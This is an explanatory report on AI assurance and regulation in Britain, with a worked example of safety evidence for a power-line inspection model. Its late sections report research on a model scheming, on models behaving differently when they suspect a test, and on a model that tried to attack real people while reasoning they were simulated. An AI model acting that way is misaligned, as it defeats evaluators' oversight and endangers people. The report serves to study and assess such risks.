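# What AI assurance covers and how it differs from regulation

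## What AI assurance is and how it differs from regulation

AI assurance is measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or an organisation's own aims. A bank that tests a lending model for bias and reports the result to its board is doing AI assurance. So is an outside auditor who inspects the same model and writes a report for the bank's customers. Regulation is the set of legal duties that a public authority can enforce. Assurance and regulation often concern the same system, and an audit report may help a company show that it has obeyed the law, but the report has legal force only if a law or a regulator gives it some.

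The definition comes from the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide for organisations new to the subject. In the guide, measuring means gathering data on how a system functions, including design documents and management records as well as test scores. Evaluating means assessing the system's risks and effects, for example against benchmarks in a standard or a regulator's guidelines. Communicating means giving the findings to the people who need them, in a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate. This last step separates assurance from ordinary testing, because a developer who tests a model and tells nobody gives no one else a reason for confidence in it.

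The guide says that AI assurance concerns the "trustworthiness" of AI systems. Nobody can measure trustworthiness without first specifying what a system has to do, so the narrower phrase "stated criteria" is more useful. Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a consultation paper from Britain's energy regulator, acknowledges that the term has no single agreed definition. Houghton and King's *AI Assurance Taxonomies* (2024), which surveyed 1,347 business leaders and managers for the government, found that 10% preferred the term "AI assurance" and 30% preferred "AI governance". Half of the respondents thought that "audit", "assessment" and "assurance" meant different things. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a system has "passed an audit" unless they know who checked it and against which criteria.

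### The model from accounting

The word "assurance" came into this field from accountancy. Investors cannot inspect a company's books themselves, so an independent auditor examines the accounts and gives an opinion they can rely on. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the British government's expert body on data and AI, applied this model to AI in December 2021. Its report *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021) takes five elements from the accounting profession: a relationship between three parties, an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion.

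Suppose an electricity network company says its AI model forecasts local demand to within an agreed margin of error. In accountants' terms, the company making the claim is the responsible party, the person who checks it is the practitioner, and whoever relies on the result, perhaps the company's board, its insurer or a regulator, is the user. The accuracy of the forecasts over one year is the subject matter, the agreed margin is the criterion, and a comparison of forecasts with meter readings is the evidence. The practitioner then concludes whether the model stayed within the margin. Without an agreed margin, the practitioner could say only that the forecasts looked good or bad, and another practitioner might reasonably disagree.

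The CDEI argues for borrowing this structure by distinguishing trust from trustworthiness. People may trust a system that does not deserve it and run risks without knowing, or they may distrust a system that works well and lose its benefits. To avoid both errors, an organisation has to find out whether the system is reliable and then explain the evidence to people with less technical knowledge. The trade association techUK reports in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that investors now ask for such evidence when they examine a company, insurers consider it when they decide on cover, and procurement teams have begun to write AI governance into contracts.

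The CDEI recognised a weakness in the analogy with accounting. Financial auditors work to detailed and widely accepted rules, but in 2021 the people who offered AI "audits" had no commonly accepted standards, so their work resembled consultancy and depended heavily on personal judgement. Some standards have appeared since, but the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) still described technical standards for AI as under development, and said this left it unclear what requirements AI systems and their assurers should have to meet.

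### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Assurance is first-party when an organisation checks its own system, second-party when a customer checks a supplier's system, and third-party when an independent outside body does the checking. An in-house team usually knows the system best and has full access to it, but its employer has an interest in a good result. Customers have more reason to be strict because any faults will affect them, but they may lack the skill or access to find those faults.

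For these reasons the CDEI concluded that first- and second-party checks would often be too weak to justify trust without independent verification. An outside auditor may need anything from a few documents to access to a model's inner workings, but the UK government's 2025 roadmap reports that firms often withhold information, partly to protect commercial secrets. Independent checks can also fail, and the CDEI cites two examples from industries with well-developed assurance. Volkswagen deceived testers by programming its cars to show false emissions figures during tests. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies, which were the independent assessors, ignored the risk that many mortgages would fail together and gave their highest grade to mortgage securities that turned out to be nearly worthless.

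Independent assurance depends on standards, certification and accreditation. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something. It may define terms, set out methods of measurement, describe how an organisation should manage a process, or set a level of performance that a product must reach. Certification is a written statement by a third party that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certifying body is competent to make such statements. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) is Britain's sole national accreditation body. The wider term "conformity assessment" covers any procedure that shows whether requirements are met, including testing, inspection and certification.

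The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 illustrates the chain. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. A company puts such a system in place, and a certification body examines it and issues a certificate. UKAS examines the certification body. This last step is recent, as UKAS was still developing accreditation for bodies that certify against the standard when the government published its roadmap in September 2025.

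Assurance depends on standards. The government's 2024 guide says that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". But a certificate can prove only what its standard covers. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 concerns how a company manages AI, and a well-managed company can still own an inaccurate model. Performance tests show whether a system meets its requirements, but not whether those requirements were right, and the CDEI notes that most accidents involving software stem from flawed requirements rather than coding or testing errors. The 2025 roadmap also warns that certifying assurance methods too early may suggest a consensus that does not exist, and that a certificate is static while good practice keeps changing.

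### Assurance beside regulation

Britain is a useful place to compare assurance with regulation, because its government has promoted the first while holding back from a general AI law. A white paper of March 2023, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles for every sector:

- safety, security and robustness;
- appropriate transparency and explainability;
- fairness;
- accountability and governance;
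- contestability and redress, meaning that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and have it put right.

IAPP's *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes these principles as non-binding. They are therefore not regulation in the strict sense, despite the white paper's title. The white paper left existing regulators to apply the principles in their own fields with the powers they already had, and proposed no new AI regulator. According to Kieran Laird of the law firm Gowling WLG, the government asked some of these regulators in February 2024 to publish their approach. The government's 2024 guide explains that the principles set out "what" AI systems should achieve, while assurance techniques and standards help organisations work out "how".

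The enforceable duties still come from elsewhere, mainly data protection, equality and consumer law and the rules of particular industries. The government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that international agreement should come before a dedicated law. The government has set no timetable for one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

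The table compares assurance in its basic, voluntary form with regulation.

| | AI assurance | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A standard, a contract or an organisation's own policy | Statute, and powers or licences that rest on statute |
| Whom it binds | Only those who agree to it | Everyone within the scope of the rule |
| What it produces | Evidence and a conclusion, such as a test report or certificate | Duties, permissions and enforcement decisions |
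| When it happens | At any stage from design to retirement, often repeatedly | Duties apply for as long as the rule covers the activity; the authority may act before use or after a breach |
| What follows from failure | Repairs, a refused certificate or a lost contract | Orders, fines, loss of a licence or, for some offences, prosecution |

A company can pass an AI assurance audit and still breach regulation. Suppose a household electricity supplier uses an AI model to set repayment plans for customers in debt. An independent auditor tests whether the model treats different age and ethnic groups alike, finds that it does, and issues a favourable report. But the company's licence also requires it to take account of what each customer can afford, and the model ignores this, so the company is in breach. The auditor may have done nothing wrong, since affordability was not among the audit criteria.

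The second company runs a local network and uses a model to decide which trees near its power lines to cut first. Its engineers review the suggestions, and the lines stay clear. Nobody has audited the model, but no rule requires an audit, and the company is not breaking any rules. If a tree brought down a line, the company would have less evidence that it had chosen and supervised the model carefully, but the lack of an audit would not in itself be an offence. Ofgem's consultation paper is consistent with both outcomes. It proposes no new legal requirements on assurance and reminds energy companies that they remain responsible for complying with the existing ones.

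### Four legal positions

The second company faces no penalty only because no law in the example requires an audit. Other laws require or reward assurance, and assurance can have four kinds of legal status.

Assurance is voluntary when the law attaches no consequence to going without it. A company may still have strong commercial reasons to obtain it. If a customer's contract requires a certificate, the supplier can face a claim for damages for failing to provide one. The supplier owes this duty to the customer under the contract, and no public authority polices it.

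A regulator can encourage assurance by publishing good practice guidance, which is advice that creates no new duty. Companies may depart from it, although they would be wise to record their reasons.

In the third position, assurance is a recognised but optional way to comply with a binding duty. A law might require a product to be safe, for instance, while the authorities accept conformity with a named technical standard as a way to show that it is. Some laws create a "presumption of conformity", under which a product that meets the standard counts as meeting the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. A company that chooses another method must make the case for it from the beginning, which gives companies a considerable incentive to use the recognised method even though it is optional.

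Finally, the law may require assurance, so that omitting it is a breach even if the system harms nobody. Under British data protection law, for example, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses, before any processing that is likely to put them at high risk. (The government's 2024 guide says that all systems using personal data need one, which goes further than the law.) The organisation carries out the assessment itself, so legally required assurance is not always independent. Many voluntary audits are more independent than compulsory ones.

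### Where the line blurs

Guidance and binding rules are less distinct in practice than in theory. Many legal duties require a company to take reasonable care, or to do what is reasonably practicable, without specifying what that involves. A court or regulator deciding whether a company did enough needs some measure of good conduct, and published guidance is an obvious candidate.

British law has long given some optional guidance formal weight in court. Ignoring the advisory parts of the Highway Code is not in itself an offence, but under the Road Traffic Act 1988 either side in a court case may use this as evidence about liability. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gives greater weight to codes of practice that the safety regulator has approved. If prosecutors prove that an employer failed to follow a relevant part of such a code, the court treats the breach of duty as proved unless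 it is satisfied that the employer complied in some other way. The code is formally optional, but the employer must justify departing from it. Guidance without statutory backing can still matter in court, because an expert witness can cite it to show what a careful company would have done.

Companies themselves may push guidance in this direction. *AI in energy*, the consultancy Frontier Economics' reply to Ofgem's consultation, asked the regulator to clarify how it would assess decisions to deploy AI and to set proportionate expectations for evidence, arguing that uncertainty might stop worthwhile investments. The request is sensible, but once a regulator has said what evidence it expects, few companies will feel free to offer less. Houghton and King found the opposite concern among some business leaders, who feared that readers would treat any assurance techniques named in an official reference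 tool as mandatory.

### Whether assurance should stay separate

One reason to keep assurance distinct from regulation is that assurance can adapt faster. Legislation takes years, and a legislature that acts early may fix the wrong requirement or, as the CDEI observed, set the bar too low. Experts can revise a test method without waiting for a new statute. Assurance is also better suited to technical detail and to differences between uses. The level of accuracy that suits a medical system would be excessive for many others, and a law specifying every case would be very long and soon out of date. Finally, if competent assurers handle routine checks, regulators can concentrate on risky, disputed or new cases.

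Assurance has an advantage over regulation in speed, but it is easy to overstate because formal assurance can be slow too. The 2025 roadmap cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost. The argument that assurance is more flexible than regulation applies better to tests and guidance than to certificates.

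A more serious objection is that assurance may become a substitute for rules. A company that chooses its own criteria and its own auditor can commission checks only on matters that affect its reputation. The CDEI itself warned of such "ethics washing". Governments face a similar temptation, because supporting an assurance industry is easier than legislating. Two parliamentary committees have raised this concern. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the existing law "patchy and confused" and recommends an AI bill and a new regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) looks at the most capable, or "frontier", models. The government's AI Security Institute tests some of these before release, but only because their developers cooperate. The committee points out that the institute is not a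 regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It argues that a government that answers to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts.

Supporters of assurance can reply that a legal duty to make a system safe or fair achieves little if nobody can tell whether a company has met it. The CDEI presented assurance as the source of that information and urged regulators to turn their concerns into requirements that an assurer can check. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks assurance is worthless, but it does not remove the worry that assurance will substitute for regulation, because it assumes that an adequate rule already exists. Without one, even excellent evidence may not oblige anyone to act.

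The business committee's own findings suggest that the two sides are closer than they appear. Its list of ten gaps in Britain's framework includes the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of safety evidence before release, both matters of assurance. It also includes the lack of statutory powers to obtain access to models and to restrict or halt their deployment. Closing these four gaps would increase assurance of frontier models in Britain and move towards making it a legal requirement rather than voluntary.

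## What counts as evidence, worked through for one system on a power network

Evidence about an AI system ranges from training records to accident reports, and each kind supports only some conclusions. In this section's example, an electricity network company photographs its overhead lines with drones, and an AI system finds defects in the photographs and ranks the repairs. The company and its figures are fictional, but the methods for gathering and judging the evidence are real.

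The network has 10,000 spans, the stretches of line between neighbouring towers or poles. Drones photograph every span once a year. An image model gives each span a score, and a score above a set threshold raises an alert. Another program ranks the alerts by the apparent severity of the defect and the number of customers who depend on the line. Engineers check the ranked list and send out repair crews. In a typical year, about 100 spans have a defect. About 20 of these defects are critical, meaning they could soon bring down a live wire. One such defect might be a cracked insulator, the glass or ceramic part that holds the wire away from the tower.

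Ofgem's consultation paper divides the life of an AI system into design, testing, deployment, monitoring and review, and the company can gather evidence at every stage.

### Design: harms, requirements and data

Before anyone builds a model, the company writes an impact assessment, an analysis of whom the system could harm and how. A missed defect could start a fire or electrocute a passer-by, while a false alarm wastes an engineer's time. Ranking by customer numbers could leave remote villages at the bottom of the list year after year, which no image recognition test would reveal. The assessment also has to cover privacy, because drones photograph gardens as well as wires. The finished document gives later testers specific harms to look for. It is evidence that the company thought about these harms, but not that they won't happen.

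The company then has to turn its concerns into testable requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), describes how to do this for machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. AMLAS begins with the hazards of the whole system and works down to properties of the model. In one example, the requirement that a car identify pedestrians at a crossing becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around each pedestrian be no more than 10% too large in any dimension.

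On the power network, "no dangerous defect should go unrepaired" might become three limits. The model must catch at least 95% of all defects, miss fewer than 1% of critical ones and raise false alarms on no more than 2% of sound spans. The company could base these limits on the record of its current helicopter patrols, since Hawkins and colleagues list an existing system as one possible source of acceptance criteria.

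Data records come next, because a model learns its task from data. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to show that their data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Photographs taken by a similar drone at a similar distance would be relevant. Completeness is harder to show, because eight types of insulator, six kinds of weather, four levels of light and five camera angles make 960 combinations, and the 100 defects from a single year cannot cover them. The developers have to record the gaps and then justify them or restrict the system's use.

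Accuracy depends largely on the labels, the notes marking which photographs show a defect. Hawkins and colleagues cite research on eye scans in which a model's error rate fell by 30% when three specialists adjudicated their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. To illustrate poor balance, they cite a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure, which performed well overall although 93.6% of its training data came from men. The power company's equivalent might be an archive with many photographs of steel towers and very few of wooden poles.

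### Testing: what an alert is worth

The company divides its photographs into three sets. Developers build the model with one and run their own tests on another, but they must never see the third, the verification set, which a separate team keeps for the final test. Under AMLAS, that team's job is to find realistic ways to make the model fail. The company should also keep all photographs of each tower in the same set, because the model could otherwise pass by memorizing a rusty bolt that appears in two sets.

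Suppose the final test shows that the model catches 95% of defects and raises false alarms on 2% of sound spans. Over the whole network, these rates would give the following result in a typical year.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective spans | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound spans | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alerts, or 32%, are real. The model makes few mistakes on sound spans, but there are 99 times as many sound spans as defective ones, so the few mistakes outnumber the successes. In general, if *d* is the share of spans with a defect, *s* the share of defects that the model catches and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

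share of alerts that are real = *sd* / (*sd* + *f*(1 − *d*)).

Here the share is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198), or 0.32. It depends heavily on *d*, which is a property of the network, not of the model. If a supplier tested the same model on 500 defective and 500 sound spans, the model would raise 475 correct alerts and 10 false ones, and the supplier could truthfully report that 98% of alerts were real. Overall accuracy is misleading too. The model gives the right answer for 9,797 of the 10,000 spans, about 98%, but a program that never raised an alert would score 99%.

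A figure of 32% may still be acceptable. Engineers look closely at 293 spans instead of 10,000, and only about one in 1,900 of the spans without an alert has a defect. Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of a wasted visit and the consequences of a missed defect, so the company needs to report both false alerts and missed defects.

Performance tests use ordinary photographs, whereas stress tests measure how far performance falls as conditions get worse. For example, testers might add blur, rain or glare, or tilt the camera. They need to describe the results in terms that engineers can use. Hawkins and colleagues discuss mathematical proofs that a model's answer for one image will stay the same if the pixel values change by less than 0.06. Even a correct proof of this kind may be of little use to an engineer who needs to know how the model performs in rain.

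In red teaming, people try to make the system fail. A red team might photograph insulators half hidden by birds' nests, or try to slip false labels into the training data. If they succeed, they have shown that a weakness exists and how to trigger it, but not how often it would matter in normal use, because they went looking for bad cases. If they find nothing, the system may be robust, or the team may have run out of time or ideas.

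### What a test without failures proves

Critical defects need a stricter test. Suppose the testers show the model 300 photographs of critical defects and it catches every one. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a model that misses one in 1,000 would usually pass the same test.

A short calculation shows how high the true rate could plausibly be. Let *p* be the probability that the model misses a critical defect. If the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run without failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

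(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, *n* trials with no failures give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, so 300 trials give a bound of about 1%. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 475 trials to support the same 1%.

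The "95%" describes the reliability of the method. If the true miss rate were above 1%, a model would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss. The probability that the rate is below 1% also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test, so it may not be 95%.

Each trial needs a critical defect, and about 20 occur on the network each year. The company would need 15 years to collect 300 from its own lines and 1,500 years to collect 30,000. It will be tempted to borrow photographs from other networks, stage defects in a training yard or generate images by computer, but each makes the calculation less reliable.

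The bound depends on four assumptions. The trials must be independent, so six photographs of one cracked insulator don't count as six trials. They must also be representative, with the same mix of equipment, weather and light as the photographs in use. The labels must be correct. The model, threshold and camera must be the same in use as they were in the test.

The company must also count every attempt. A model that misses 1% of critical defects has about a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. If developers tried 20 such models, each on 300 new photographs, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one passed. Readers could not distinguish a report that mentioned only the successful model from good evidence.

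### Deployment: from a tested model to a tested system

All this evidence concerns the model, but the public's safety depends on the whole arrangement of drones, software, engineers and crews, which can fail even if the model is good. Ofgem wants assurance to cover the whole system's behaviour, its integration with operational controls and the possibility of cascading impacts, but has not yet said what evidence would be enough.

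The company could gather such evidence through a shadow deployment, in which the new system runs under real conditions while an established one still makes the decisions. The helicopter patrols would continue for a year, and the company would compare their findings with the model's alerts. The evidence would be realistic but sparse. If the model caught 95 of the year's 100 defects, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%.

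The company also needs to test how its engineers use the alerts. In a human-oversight trial, engineers assess alerts for which the organisers already know the right answers. About a third of the alerts should be real, as in normal work, because people who expect most alerts to be false may dismiss them more readily. Suppose the model flags 95 of the 100 defects and the engineers wrongly dismiss 10% of those real alerts. The system as a whole then catches only about 86 defects. Engineers may also trust the software so much that they stop looking at spans without an alert. Hawkins and colleagues want designers to take this tendency, called automation bias, into account when they decide how much safety should depend on the model.

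The order of the list matters as well. If crews can visit only 100 of the 293 alerts before winter, and the ranking is no better than chance, they will reach about 32 of the 95 real defects the model found. A test of image recognition would not reveal a poor ranking.

Some failures arise where one piece of software passes information to another. For example, fog might spoil the photographs of 200 spans, so that the model returns no score for them. If the control room's maintenance software treats a missing score as "no defect", those spans will appear safe. At the usual rate, two of them have a defect. The model itself misses five, so the total number of missed defects would rise from five to seven. An integration test should therefore include missing, late and corrupted data, and check that each alert reaches the right crew with the right location.

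Cascading faults are the hardest to test. Networks have spare capacity so that customers keep their supply if one line fails. Suppose that each of two parallel lines has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a storm. If the failures are independent, both lines will fail in only one storm in 10,000. But the same model inspected both lines. If it cannot recognise a crack in one type of insulator, and both lines use that type, they may well fail together, in as many as one storm in 100. The power they carried would then flow through other lines and might overload them. An average miss rate does not show whether the misses cluster on particular equipment, so the company has to check for this and then simulate the loss of several lines at once.

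AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, and Hawkins and colleagues warn against using it on its own. The York group has since published SACE, eight-stage guidance for whole systems in their surroundings. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* places SACE above AMLAS.

### Monitoring, drift and review

The company also keeps an incident log. Under AMLAS the log begins before deployment, with a list of the errors that developers expect and how the rest of the system will respond to them. Once the system is in use, staff add the errors and near misses that occur. They should also record how many spans the system inspected, because ten errors in 1,000 inspections is a rate 100 times higher than ten in 100,000.

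An engineer who inspects a span soon discovers whether the alert was false. Missed defects are harder to count because nobody inspects the spans without an alert. The company could send crews to 300 of these 9,707 spans, chosen at random. If they found nothing, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1%, or about 97 missed defects, which is nearly as many as the whole network is likely to have. The company can learn more from defects discovered in other ways, such as through a fault, a storm patrol or a call from a farmer. Staff can look up the model's score for each one.

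The company must also watch for drift, a change in the system's inputs or surroundings that makes earlier test results unreliable. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using statistics to compare the model's inputs with its training data. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The company sorts its photographs into categories and compares the share in each category at the time of the test, *b*, with the share now, *a*:

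PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*)

Σ means the results for all categories are added together. If nothing has changed, the index is zero. Suppose the company moves its drone flights from summer to November, when there is less light.

| Photographs | Share in test (*b*) | Share in November (*a*) | (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 0.018 |
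| Bright | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.226 |

A rule of thumb from credit scoring is that an index between 0.1 and 0.25 indicates a moderate shift, and a higher index indicates a large one. These limits are only a convention, and safety depends on how the shift affects the error rate. Suppose the model catches 98% of defects in medium and bright photographs but only 83% in dark ones. It catches 95% overall with the summer mix but 92% with the November mix, so it no longer meets its requirement even though nobody has changed it.

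The bound for critical defects is also weaker for dark photographs. If 60 of the 300 test photographs were dark, the test supports a bound of only about 5% for them. The overall bound of 1% applied to the summer mix of photographs and does not necessarily hold in November.

The company needs a separate alarm for equipment the model has never seen, because the index may not detect it. Categories based on brightness would not reveal a new insulator that cracks in an unfamiliar way. If the company used insulator types as its categories instead, a type absent from the test would have a *b* of zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

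At the review stage, the company decides whether the old evidence still supports the current use. New software can make that evidence out of date overnight. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many AI applications depend on models that an outside supplier may update without notice. The company's contract should therefore require the supplier to announce changes, and the company should repeat the relevant tests before using a new version. Besides reading the company's summary, an independent reviewer would choose new photographs, check a sample of the labels and compare the incident log with the repair crews' own records.

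### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case connects these documents in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. None of the documents shows by itself that the system is safe. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the law now requires safety cases in some industries. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

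A safety case has three main elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model misses fewer than 1% of critical defects". Evidence is facts that people can check, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. People often leave the argument out because it seems obvious, but it tends to contain unstated assumptions.

AMLAS provides a way to build such a case for a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

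1. define the component's role in the safety of the whole system;
2. set safety requirements for the model;
3. gather and check the data;
4. build the model;
5. verify it on data that the developers have not seen;
6. deploy it in the wider system and test it there.

At each stage the developers produce evidence and fill in a template for one part of the argument. If a test fails, they return to an earlier stage. The full process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for the pedestrian-detecting component of an emergency braking system. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses of the process in healthcare, the car industry and aerospace. AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before deployment, which suits the power company. *Assuring the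 Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for models that learn by trial and error.

For the power company, the main claim might be that the new system, when engineers use it on this network in daylight, leaves no more critical defects unrepaired than the helicopter patrols did. Four smaller claims support it:

- The model misses fewer than 1% of critical defects. The evidence is the test on 300 photographs.
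- The test photographs represent the network. The evidence is the data records.
- Engineers and maintenance software act correctly on the alerts. The evidence comes from the oversight trial, the integration tests and the shadow deployment.
- The company will notice if conditions change. The evidence is the drift alarm and the incident log.

The argument is that few critical defects will go unrepaired if the model rarely misses one and staff act on its alerts and watch for changes. The case also needs a figure for the helicopter patrols, because without one nobody can judge the comparison in the main claim.

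The weakest claim is probably that the test photographs represent the network. Suppose a reviewer finds in the data records that the 300 photographs show only 50 different pieces of equipment, each from six angles. If the model recognises a crack from one angle, it will probably recognise it from the others, so the company has closer to 50 independent trials than 300. The upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 6%. With 20 critical defects a year, the company had thought it would miss at most one every five years, but now it can't rule out missing more than one a year.

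The reviewer also finds that none of the 50 came from the coast, where salt corrodes metal fittings. The company could reasonably collect more photographs, or narrow the claim to inland lines and keep the helicopter patrols on the coast. The model may be as good as the company believed, but the evidence does not yet justify the claim.

Like any performance test, the case does not show whether the requirement was right. AMLAS assumes that engineers have correctly worked out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe.

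### The objection from confirmation bias

Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe may look for favourable evidence and overlook the rest. The engineer Nancy Leveson has raised this objection to safety cases for years. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research which found that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

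Both sides of this dispute cite the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* presents the accident as an example of a paperwork culture, in which people write elaborate arguments about safety but do little to achieve it. As Hawkins recounts, the official inquiry called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", but also concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss. The accident therefore shows that a bad safety case can give false comfort, but not that engineers would do better without one.

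Defenders of safety cases largely accept that the bias exists. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the criticism credible, but they note that the same questions apply to any other safety activity. A company that only collected test reports would have the same interest in a favourable answer, and outsiders would find its reasoning harder to examine because nobody had written it down.

The stronger part of the reply is a change of method. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes searching for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it, an essential part of the case. It also recommends a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. In Hawkins's proposed method, the team looks for challenges after each layer of the argument instead of waiting for a review at the end. On the power network, a photograph of a critical defect that the model missed would count directly against the claim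 about the miss rate. Discovering that 300 photographs show only 50 objects would remove most of the support for the claim without showing that it is false.

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that, without a systematic process, the search for defeaters can itself become superficial and suffer from confirmation bias. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt, so that reviewers can follow how it was handled. This should make awkward doubts harder to forget, although someone still has to think of them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) expects developers to argue for the safety of their own systems as strongly as they can, and relies on a separate "negative part" of the case for finding weaknesses.

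Outside reviewers can find gaps in a developer's safety case. In one such case, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining it, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes. They found that the case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or across Google.

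They also challenged DeepMind's central premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it had inferred that an AI model would need exceptional stealth to do so. Their counterexample was the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty software update passed through ordinary controls without any stealth and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A faulty model update might reach every line on a power network in the same way.

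The review found serious gaps with little help from the developer, which supports the claim that structured challenge can find them. But one review cannot show how many gaps remained, or how much the method contributed compared with simply having new people look at the case. The practical lesson for the power company is to have people with no stake in the launch search for defeaters, and to let them see the data records. A reviewer who saw only "300 trials, no failures" would have had no reason to ask about the 50 insulators.

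### Language models that recognise tests

The company's image model does not reason about its situation, so it will not behave differently because it is being tested. That might change if the company added a language-model agent, which can plan and carry out a series of steps, to read the alerts and issue repair orders.

The UK's AI Security Institute warned in December 2026 that such systems are becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In 96% of cases in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

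This threatens the assumption that test conditions represent normal use. Suppose an agent completed 300 test tasks without a failure but mentioned in 96% of them that it might be in a test. That would leave only 12 tasks without such a mention, and 12 trials without a failure support an upper bound of about 22% on the failure rate. This count is deliberately pessimistic, because an agent may mention a possible test and then behave as it would have anyway. To count all 300 tasks, a company would need evidence that suspecting a test did not change the agent's behavior.

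Such evidence is scarce. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of transcripts contained signs that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice by the model. Cheema complains that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or whether the change was for better or worse.

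Bad behaviour in a test keeps more of its value as evidence than good behaviour does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside its test. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this conclusion. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. If the power company's agent cancelled an urgent repair in a simulation, the company should take the failure seriously. If the agent behaved perfectly, the company would still be wise to require an engineer's approval before the agent could cancel a real repair.

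## How Britain's energy regulator is developing AI assurance

The power company in the previous section would answer to Ofgem, the independent regulator of energy markets and networks in England, Scotland and Wales. Parliament gives Ofgem its powers, and its main objective is to protect present and future energy consumers, which includes keeping their supplies secure. Companies need a licence to supply households or run a network, and Ofgem can penalise those that breach their licence conditions. Ofgem has so far relied on these general conditions for AI and added advice. It recommends that companies test and monitor their AI systems, but skipping a test does not by itself breach a company's licence. Assurance in British energy is therefore in the second of the four legal positions, where guidance encourages it.

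### From existing rules to guidance on AI

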